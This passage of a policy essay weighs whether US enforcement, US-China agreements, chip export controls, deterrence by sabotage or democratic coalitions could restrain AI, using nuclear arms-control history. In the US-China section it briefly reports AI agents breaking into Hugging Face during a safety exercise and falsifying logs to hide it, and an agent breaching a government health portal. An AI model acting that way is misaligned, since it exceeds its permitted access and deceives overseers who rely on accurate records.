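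Most of the remaining cases of free cooperation were also easy ones. Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear-armed enemy nearby, South Africa disarmed as the threat to it faded, and countries left the landmine ban when the danger to them grew. Peace between the blocs was a hard case, but it relied on the threat of annihilation, and luck may have played a part.

Even if past restraint depended on American enforcement, it is still part of humanity's record, because a hegemon is a human institution. American officials and legislators chose to spend money and political credit on restraining others. People have always used authority to solve problems that volunteers could not, and a town's peace is still real when police maintain it. This argument is a good answer to the view that humanity is incapable of restraint, but it doesn't show that equals can restrain one another, which is what matters if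 no state is dominant.

### World government and nuclear weapons

The longest-running debate about a global guardian concerns nuclear weapons. Deudney sorts the answers into three schools. The repair school treats the bomb as one more weapon, which states can manage through strategy and military strength. The reform school relies on deterrence and tries to make it safer through diplomacy and arms control. The revolution school believes survival requires a different world order. It was strongest between 1945 and about 1960, when many people expected a nuclear war soon unless the world changed. Limited American leadership belongs to the reform school because it leaves states and their arsenals in place.

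The revolutionaries disagree about whether the new order has to be a state. Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that it does. He calls for a "Weberian" world state, named after the sociologist Max Weber, which would hold all nuclear weapons and be strong enough to stop anyone from making more. If a member kept its own bombs, the world government could not coerce it, and a quarrel between the two might end in war or the government's collapse.

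According to Craig, Deudney objects that a world state could kill its own citizens with impunity and that nobody could escape from it. Deudney also considers such a state unnecessary. Ordinary states are powerful and centralised partly because they face foreign enemies, and a world government would have none. It could therefore be a federation without a strong centre, in which laws, divided powers and arms control bodies keep every part in check.

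Craig replies that such a federation would amount to a Pax Americana, and that illiberal nuclear powers would reject it. His main evidence comes from 1946, when the American government's Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that international agencies inspect and regulate atomic energy everywhere. The United States would gradually transfer its atomic materials, facilities and knowledge to a United Nations commission. The Soviet Union would have had to admit mostly Western inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. The American government considered even this plan too risky once it learned about Soviet atomic spies.

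President Harry Truman then asked the financier Bernard Baruch to prepare a new version. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, the United States would hand over nothing until a full inspection system was working. The Security Council could punish any country with a secret atomic project, and no member could veto the punishment. American officials knew that Moscow had such a project, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had written that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough. The Soviet Union abstained from the final vote, and the plan failed.

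This supports the claim that free cooperation can fail when security is at stake, but it also weakens the case for a guardian. The United States had the only atomic bombs and an enormous economic lead, and still no guardian emerged. According to Craig, states will give up their weapons for good only if a world government can guarantee that everyone else has done the same, but they will refuse a government that a rival dominates. They would have to trust the guardian before it could give that guarantee. One failure, which involved Stalin and a spy scandal, does not prove that every later attempt would fail, but it suggests that the need for a guardian is not enough to produce one.

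### How likely a world government is

A guardian might also develop slowly. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) links world government to problems that harm everyone but that each country would rather leave to others. If such problems grow, states may give more authority to common institutions.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, find support for this in the main theories of international relations. They define a world system of governance as one that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with an authority that its members accept, and makes cooperation much easier. Either a close union of sovereign states or a world state could qualify. The political scientist Alexander Wendt expects a world state within about 200 years. He reasons that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and that this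 recognition is secure only if a higher authority can enforce it. Liberal theorists expect trade, institutions and democracy to tie states together until war is practically impossible.

Jebari and Adler think such a system is more likely to take centuries than millennia, partly because trade grew from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022. But nearly all of that growth had happened by 2008. They also cite the growth of international institutions, yet the United States, which did more than any other country to build the postwar ones, is now withdrawing from dozens of international bodies. Bostrom extrapolates from a much longer trend, from bands of hunters to nation states and international bodies, and believes a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. A trend that long can survive many reversals, which also makes it a poor guide to when a singleton would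 form.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer doubts that a global guardian will emerge. He argues that international institutions serve the interests of powerful states, so other states will not submit to them peacefully. He also argues that oceans make it too hard for one state to conquer the rest. Jebari and Adler leave the first objection to other liberals. They reply to the second that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyber warfare let states use force at greater distances than before. But reaching a distant country is much easier than ruling it, and a country with nuclear weapons could retaliate against a conqueror.

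Slow unification would also leave a long period of danger. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that rate held, the risk over Wendt's 200 years would be about 31 percent. Bostrom worries that someone could publish a dangerous discovery and leave governments only days to respond, and a world government that might arrive in 2226 would not help with that.

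### What limited leadership left undone

A limited hegemon has to do less than a global guardian. The United States did not have to restrain everyone, because many states complied willingly once they expected others to comply. It shared the work with the Soviet Union, the main nuclear exporters and the donors to the ozone fund. It also acted largely in its own interest, which made it more likely to keep doing its part. This arrangement often worked well enough for dangers that grow gradually with each violation, such as the spread of nuclear weapons.

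Self-interest also limits what such a leader will do. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) contrasts national security with "existential security", which treats humanity as a single group worthy of collective survival. A hegemon provides existential security only where it coincides with its own national security. Washington, for instance, accepted Pakistan's bomb programme while it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

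Whether nine nuclear-armed states amount to failure depends partly on how dangerous each one is. Kenneth Waltz, whose work Craig discusses, argued that fear of nuclear retaliation prevents war so reliably that efforts to stop the spread of the bomb are futile and counterproductive. On that view, American enforcement achieved little of value even where it succeeded. But if every additional nuclear state makes a war or an accident more likely, stopping most of the candidates was an achievement.

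The enforcers' own arsenals were a more serious gap. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet, and no hegemon could make either country give them up. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the two countries had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the risk of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. Waltz and Mueller considered the danger very low throughout. If the higher estimates are right, limited leadership restrained a lesser danger, and humanity avoided nuclear war between the two countries partly by luck.

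Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union did more to reduce their nuclear arsenals than enforcement did. Deudney credits a series of treaties, and the settlement that ended the Cold War, with substantial reductions. The world total is now roughly 12,000 warheads. These agreements have been breaking down since about 2000, and the United States withdrew from several of them. Deudney thinks states failed to persist with measures that were working, while critics conclude that arms control failed. Limited leadership therefore needed the strongest powers to cooperate freely in dealing with the danger they themselves posed.

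The enforcer also loses support because it is exempt from the rules it enforces. In the roundtable by Craig and colleagues, Craig describes a growing disarmament movement that sees the nonproliferation regime as an enemy because it locks in the existing nuclear order. A guardian would disarm the present nuclear powers, but it might be exempt itself. Bostrom suggests that a global authority could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to rebuild one, which would make the guardian the only party exempt from its ban.

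### What restrains an enforcer

Rivals were probably the strongest restraint on the United States. It could not attack the Soviet Union without risking its own destruction, and it had to take Soviet interests into account in Europe. Monteiro found that after the Soviet collapse, the United States spent an unusually large share of its time at war. Other causes contributed, including the attacks of September 2001, but the change is what one would expect if a restraint had disappeared. A new rival does not necessarily replace an old one. Craig's *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution* discusses the theory of Brooks and Wohlforth, who argue that geography and the structure of world politics discouraged other states from combining against the United States.

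American voters could also restrain their government, though mostly after it had acted. Public opinion helped end the war in Vietnam, but President George W. Bush won re-election in 2004, the year after he invaded Iraq. Most of the people American policy affected could not vote in American elections, including the South Koreans when President Carter planned to withdraw the troops who protected them.

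Allies had another kind of influence because they could leave or arm themselves, even if these alternatives were worse than American protection. France left NATO's integrated command in 1966, and the possibility of a West German bomb helped European governments gain a role in American nuclear planning.

A global guardian would face few of the outside pressures that restrain states today. Bostrom notes that competitors may overtake a badly governed state, other countries may intervene, its people may emigrate, and better ideas may reach it from abroad. Reformers can also point to more successful societies as a model. A singleton that went bad would face none of these pressures, because no society would exist outside it. If its surveillance could detect every internal challenge, it might last forever.

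Restraints from within would still be possible. In a democratic world government, everyone subject to its power could vote, which was never true of American hegemony. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies. He also describes a surveillance system that works only if several independent parties permit it. Deudney, in earlier work that Jebari and Adler summarise, would similarly require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use weapons.

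Dividing power in this way can make a guardian slower to act when it should. Suppose each of five authorities has a 95 percent chance of approving action in a real emergency and a 20 percent chance of approving an abuse of power. If all five must agree, the guardian acts in only 77 percent of emergencies but almost never commits an abuse. If three are enough, it acts in 99.9 percent of emergencies and commits about 6 percent of the abuses it considers. Majority rule therefore looks far better than a single authority, but only if the five decide independently. A party that captured three of them would control the guardian, and no outside state could remove it.

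## Whether the same kind of enforcement could restrain AI

No guardian exists, and AI may become dangerous long before anyone could build one. Governments that want to restrain AI will have to use what restrained earlier technologies, mainly pressure from a leading state and agreements between rivals. How well these would work depends on who has to hold back.

One task is to keep dangerous AI systems away from weaker states and private groups, including terrorists and criminal hackers. American enforcement kept nuclear weapons from South Korea and Taiwan, but not from North Korea. Private groups were less of a worry with nuclear weapons, because none could make its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

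American enforcement never restrained a rival of similar strength. The Soviet Union limited its arsenal only by agreement.

Somebody may also have to restrain the country that enforces limits on AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States keep its nuclear weapons. The United States did accept cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but it expected to gain from the cuts.

AI probably requires all of this at once. Some of the most alarming recent incidents began with an American company's systems, so a rule that bound only China or weaker states would not have prevented them. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had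 breached a government health data portal.

### Chips and enriched uranium

American nuclear enforcement had several advantages. Bomb-making depended on a chokepoint, a material or product with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. Many of the states under pressure depended on the United States. Their programmes took years and left traces that spies and satellites could find. The Soviet Union usually wanted the same result. Where a rule had to cover every country, as with ozone, the United States was willing to follow it too.

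For AI, the obvious chokepoint is the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large models. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, compare these chips with uranium. They want governments to know where every high-end chip is and to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

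The comparison works well for supply. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a country that has bought some will need more, whereas a finished bomb can last for decades without further help from whoever supplied the uranium.

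AI is harder to control than nuclear material. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian users, and inspectors can weigh it. Millions of AI chips go to ordinary businesses, and a customer can rent chips in another country and use them remotely. Programmers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips, so a fixed limit on chips gradually allows more capable AI. A finished model is easy to copy because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in computer files, and no government can recall them once a developer has published them.

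Open-weight models, whose weights are published, already come fairly close to the best private ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines many tests into one index, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led in late September 2026 with a score of 58. The best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 46.3 by Xiaomi's own account. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leaders by about three months on average, though the gap may have changed since.

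Restricting a dangerous model may therefore only delay the release of an equivalent, but that delay can be very useful. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it. Suppose software companies need nine months to repair the flaws that such a model can find. If an open-weight equivalent appears after three months, attackers have six months to use it. Chip controls that extended the delay to nine months would remove that danger without stopping anyone permanently. Nuclear enforcement had to achieve more than a delay, because no similar repair could protect a city from a bomb.

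### American chip controls in 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but its policy has changed direction several times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences around the world and controlled exports of some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. The terms limited exports to China to half the number shipped to American customers and subjected the chips to independent testing and a 25 percent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

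Nvidia's chip sales to China stayed small. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping them and gave no reason. The two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, were never available to Chinese buyers.

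China was also limiting the trade. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors, had not let them in. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). American officials could threaten Taiwan's fuel supply in the 1970s because Taiwan wanted the fuel, but a threat to withhold chips is weaker against a country that is already refusing them.

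Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips by renting them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required exporters to get a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The stock in Hong Kong is 800 times this limit.

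The rule also covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This is a familiar kind of hegemonic enforcement, and it shows some sign of working on countries that cannot make advanced chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, though Malaysia may have had its own reasons.

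The American government was divided over the rule. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to issue the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign of the split. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a new law, so its legal authority to issue the rule is open to doubt. The same rule formally abolished the control on model weights, which nobody had enforced.

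Enforcement currently costs the United States little. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said total revenue would not fall because many other customers were waiting. If that demand weakened, American companies would have a stronger reason to lobby against the controls.

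A more basic limitation of the chip controls as a safety measure is that they restrict who gets computing power, whatever the buyer does with it. A Chinese company cannot regain access by testing its models more carefully or keeping their weights secret. South Korea could keep American protection by complying, but China has no such option under the chip controls. The controls may therefore slow Chinese developers but give them little reason to be careful.

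### How multipolar AI is

American control of chips may still make the AI world less multipolar than it looks. The highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, both in San Francisco. The United States claims the right to license many chips made abroad with American technology, and the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands have mostly gone along with its restrictions. If China cannot train leading models without these chips, its position is closer to South Korea's in 1975 than to the Soviet Union's, and limited hegemony might be enough to restrain AI.

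That probably overstates American power. The three leading open-weight models in Xiaomi's comparison all came from Beijing companies, despite four years of chip controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump made a similar concession when he defended sales of older chips, saying, "You have to understand, China makes chips too" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

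China has chokepoints of its own. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and it has banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November 2026. Cutting off these supplies would wreck a trade truce that Beijing values, but Washington has to consider the possibility each time it tightens the chip rules. South Korea had no similar leverage, and it had no nuclear weapons to rule out the use of force against it.

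The United States can make AI development more expensive for China, but it probably cannot make China obey a rule that Beijing opposes. It has much more leverage over countries that do not make advanced chips and have no other supplier. Trump said in November that he would penalise American companies for building data centres abroad. This would make foreign customers rely on computers inside the United States, which Washington could monitor or cut off. It would also give those customers a reason to buy from China.

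### Speed and secrecy

Large data centres are as visible from above as South Africa's test site was, but a photograph does not show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so even enforcing that rule requires officials to find out what the chips are doing.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider the difficulty of inspection the main obstacle to arms control for AI. They contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania and the research organisation RAND. Nuclear work uses distinctive equipment in a fairly small industry, whereas AI is used throughout the economy and its military and civilian versions often do the same thing.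 Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would learn military and commercial secrets, so governments would refuse them entry. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

Enforcement has also been slow compared with the technology. Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and formally replaced it eighteen months later. A delay like that mattered little in nuclear diplomacy, where programmes and negotiations usually lasted years. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most of the economically valuable work that people do on computers. If he is roughly right, a rule could be out of date before it took effect.

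Brundage thinks speed is a danger in itself, because competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, worries more about a long period in which governments do not know what their rivals can do and may misjudge them. She suggests a faster but more open race could be more stable. But a race seems unlikely to be open when each side expects to gain from surprise.

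### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Like the Cold War superpowers, the United States and China share an interest in nonproliferation, because terrorists with powerful AI might attack either of them. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". This protocol is the closest thing to joint enforcement that the two governments have discussed.

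In September they announced something more modest. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

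Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned greater cooperation on AI. The next day Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not explain what these would be, when they would start or whom they would bind. KJZZ describes the trip as producing agreements to keep talking. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

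An incident channel is more like the Cold War hotlines than the NPT, since it can stop an accident from becoming a war but does not deny any country a technology. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even before using such a channel, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify. McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

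A shared fear of terrorists may not be enough to get the American and Chinese governments to restrain AI through joint enforcement, because each also wants to beat the other in AI. By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union could each do the other terrible damage, so they gave up little by agreeing to a treaty that kept nuclear weapons from third countries. By contrast, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think it has enough AI.

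American and Chinese interests also differ over open-weight models. Chinese companies publish the leading ones and gain foreign users by doing so. To keep powerful models from private groups, Beijing would have to make these companies stop publishing them, and some of their users would probably switch to American products. Beijing might change its mind if someone used a Chinese open-weight model in a serious attack on China, much as the United States and the Soviet Union changed their minds about allies having nuclear weapons after quarrelling with France and China. But copies of the weights would already be widespread by then.

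### Whether the United States would accept limits

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On the same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Around the time of Xi's visit that month, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

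The accord may improve how the companies behave, but it does little for an agreement with China. Beijing cannot check whether American companies keep promises they have made to the White House, and it gets nothing if they do.

Xi has sounded more willing to accept limits. He called for AI to stay under human control at the September summit, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. This is weak evidence of what China would do, because a country that is slightly behind gains from any rule that slows the leader. The two governments have accepted one small limit together, a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. That was closer to what Keohane calls harmony than to cooperation, since neither government had shown any wish to hand the decision to a machine.

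### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states will restrain each other through fear, and to some extent already do. They do not expect voluntary limits to work. If one state seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, other states would fear that it might lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Those states could respond by secretly sabotaging the training, hacking the data centre or, in the extreme, bombing it. Every state would expect this, so none would dare to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

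The plan also includes a nonproliferation policy for everyone other than the great powers. Governments would track chips, protect the weights of the strongest models from theft, and encourage AI companies to detect and refuse dangerous requests, as companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. The plan looks much like the Cold War, with deterrence between the great powers and enforcement against weaker actors. One merit is that it would also restrain the United States, because China could threaten American projects.

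Such deterrence depends heavily on guesswork. Suppose China would suffer 100 units of harm if an American project gave Washington lasting dominance. Sabotage would have a 60 percent chance of stopping the project, but American retaliation would do China 10 units of harm. If China puts the chance of dominance at 20 percent, sabotage prevents 12 units of harm on average, so it attacks. At 10 percent, sabotage prevents only 6, so it waits. Nobody knows the true chance of dominance, and a nervous adviser could easily double the estimate.

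Karl Mueller argues in the Perry World House collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He also notes that the victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to punish. In the example, this would reduce the expected cost of 10 and make an attack more attractive. James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that AI will let any state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or block its missiles. If leaders accept his view, they have less reason to attack a rival's data centres, but this also weakens the threat that is supposed to restrain AI projects.

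The nuclear record offers little support for preventive attacks between equals. Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacked, but none of them could reply with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test and decided against it. To make their system safer, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Rivals would have to agree on much of this, so even deterrence would require a fair amount of free cooperation.

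### Leadership by democracies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and deny them to adversaries. Other countries might eventually join. At home, he wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models, and governments to have the power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for an American-led coalition in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Ryan (2026) criticizes Amodei's essay in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute.

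A coalition would have advantages because its members already control the chip supply, trust one another more than they trust China, and could offer access to chips as a reward for accepting the rules. The ozone agreement's trade limits worked in a similar way, but outsiders could join that agreement by giving up certain chemicals, which is far more feasible than becoming a trusted democracy to buy chips. Amodei has a commercial interest in denying chips to China, since that handicaps his company's Chinese competitors. In September he also called for global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI.

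Ryan objects that the coalition could not send inspectors beyond its borders, although the dangers would cross them. A weapon designed with AI threatens people regardless of their government's alliances, and countries that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to obey them. The essay mentions developing countries only as possible recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyber defences leave many of them badly exposed. The NPT and the IAEA, by contrast, included rivals. Ryan would start with talks on verification in the UN General Assembly and give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition.

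The history supports the first half of this criticism better than the second. The NPT needed the Soviet Union, and a coalition that excludes China cannot restrain it. But the two superpowers wrote most of the NPT, and the IAEA cannot punish anyone. Ryan admits that inspection is difficult, and recalls that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A UN body for AI would need the consent of both the United States and China. Broad participation might still make countries more willing to comply.

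### Proposals for shared enforcement

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". Because controlling all AI would be too intrusive, members would try only to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They might require verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Fewer inspectors would then need to enter civilian data centres. The cartel would also give private companies a role, which the nuclear treaties never had to do. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from rich markets.

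The cartel's weakness is that much of the danger comes from civilian AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a company's own tests, and a terrorist would want help from an ordinary commercial or open-weight model. The cartel might reduce misunderstandings between armies but keep little from private groups.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model and ban some kinds of research. Members would track chips and check how they are used. Because the agreement would restrain the two leaders too, it is the most complete of these proposals and the hardest to achieve. The researchers concede that the political will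 does not yet exist.

### What joint enforcement would need

The American and Soviet partnership is a closer precedent than American hegemony for keeping dangerous AI from weaker states and private groups. China can supply much of what the United States withholds, just as the Soviet Union could have armed its clients. China makes its own chips, and its companies give away capable models. American controls can delay the spread of dangerous AI, but they cannot prevent it as long as Beijing allows those releases.

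A partnership would need both governments to control their own companies. The superpowers owned their bombs, but private companies own most leading AI models and can publish them without permission or lose control of them. Neither the voluntary accord nor the incident channel gives the US government the authority to promise China that American companies will comply.

The two governments would also need a line as clear as the NPT's ban on nuclear explosives. They could ban publishing the weights of any model that, in an agreed test, gives serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could be a first step. Such a ban would avoid part of the dead zone because publication is public, so each side could see at once if the other's companies had broken the rule. Secret transfers and theft would be much harder to detect.

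As with the NPT, most other countries would have to accept the rule willingly, because the two powers could coerce only a few. Poorer countries now get strong AI models free, so they would lose out under a ban on publishing the most capable ones. They might accept it in exchange for cheap access to the same models through companies' servers. The NPT made a similar promise of peaceful technology, and many states felt cheated. A fund like the one for ozone, in which recipients have half the votes, would be easier to trust.

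Even a successful partnership of this kind would leave American and Chinese companies free to build more powerful systems, just as the NPT left the superpowers free to build more warheads. The superpowers began to limit their arsenals in 1972, when each had plenty of missiles and could count the other's by satellite. Nobody yet has a comparable way to measure AI capabilities.

Until someone can enforce limits on AI, restraint by the United States and China will depend largely on what each fears from its own systems. If American officials came to believe that a careless AI project endangered Americans more than a Chinese lead would, they would have a reason to slow down alone, as they did with CFCs. Chinese officials could reach the same conclusion about their own projects. Trump's worry that the technology may be "too super" is a slight sign of such a change, but he has not announced any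 limit on American companies.
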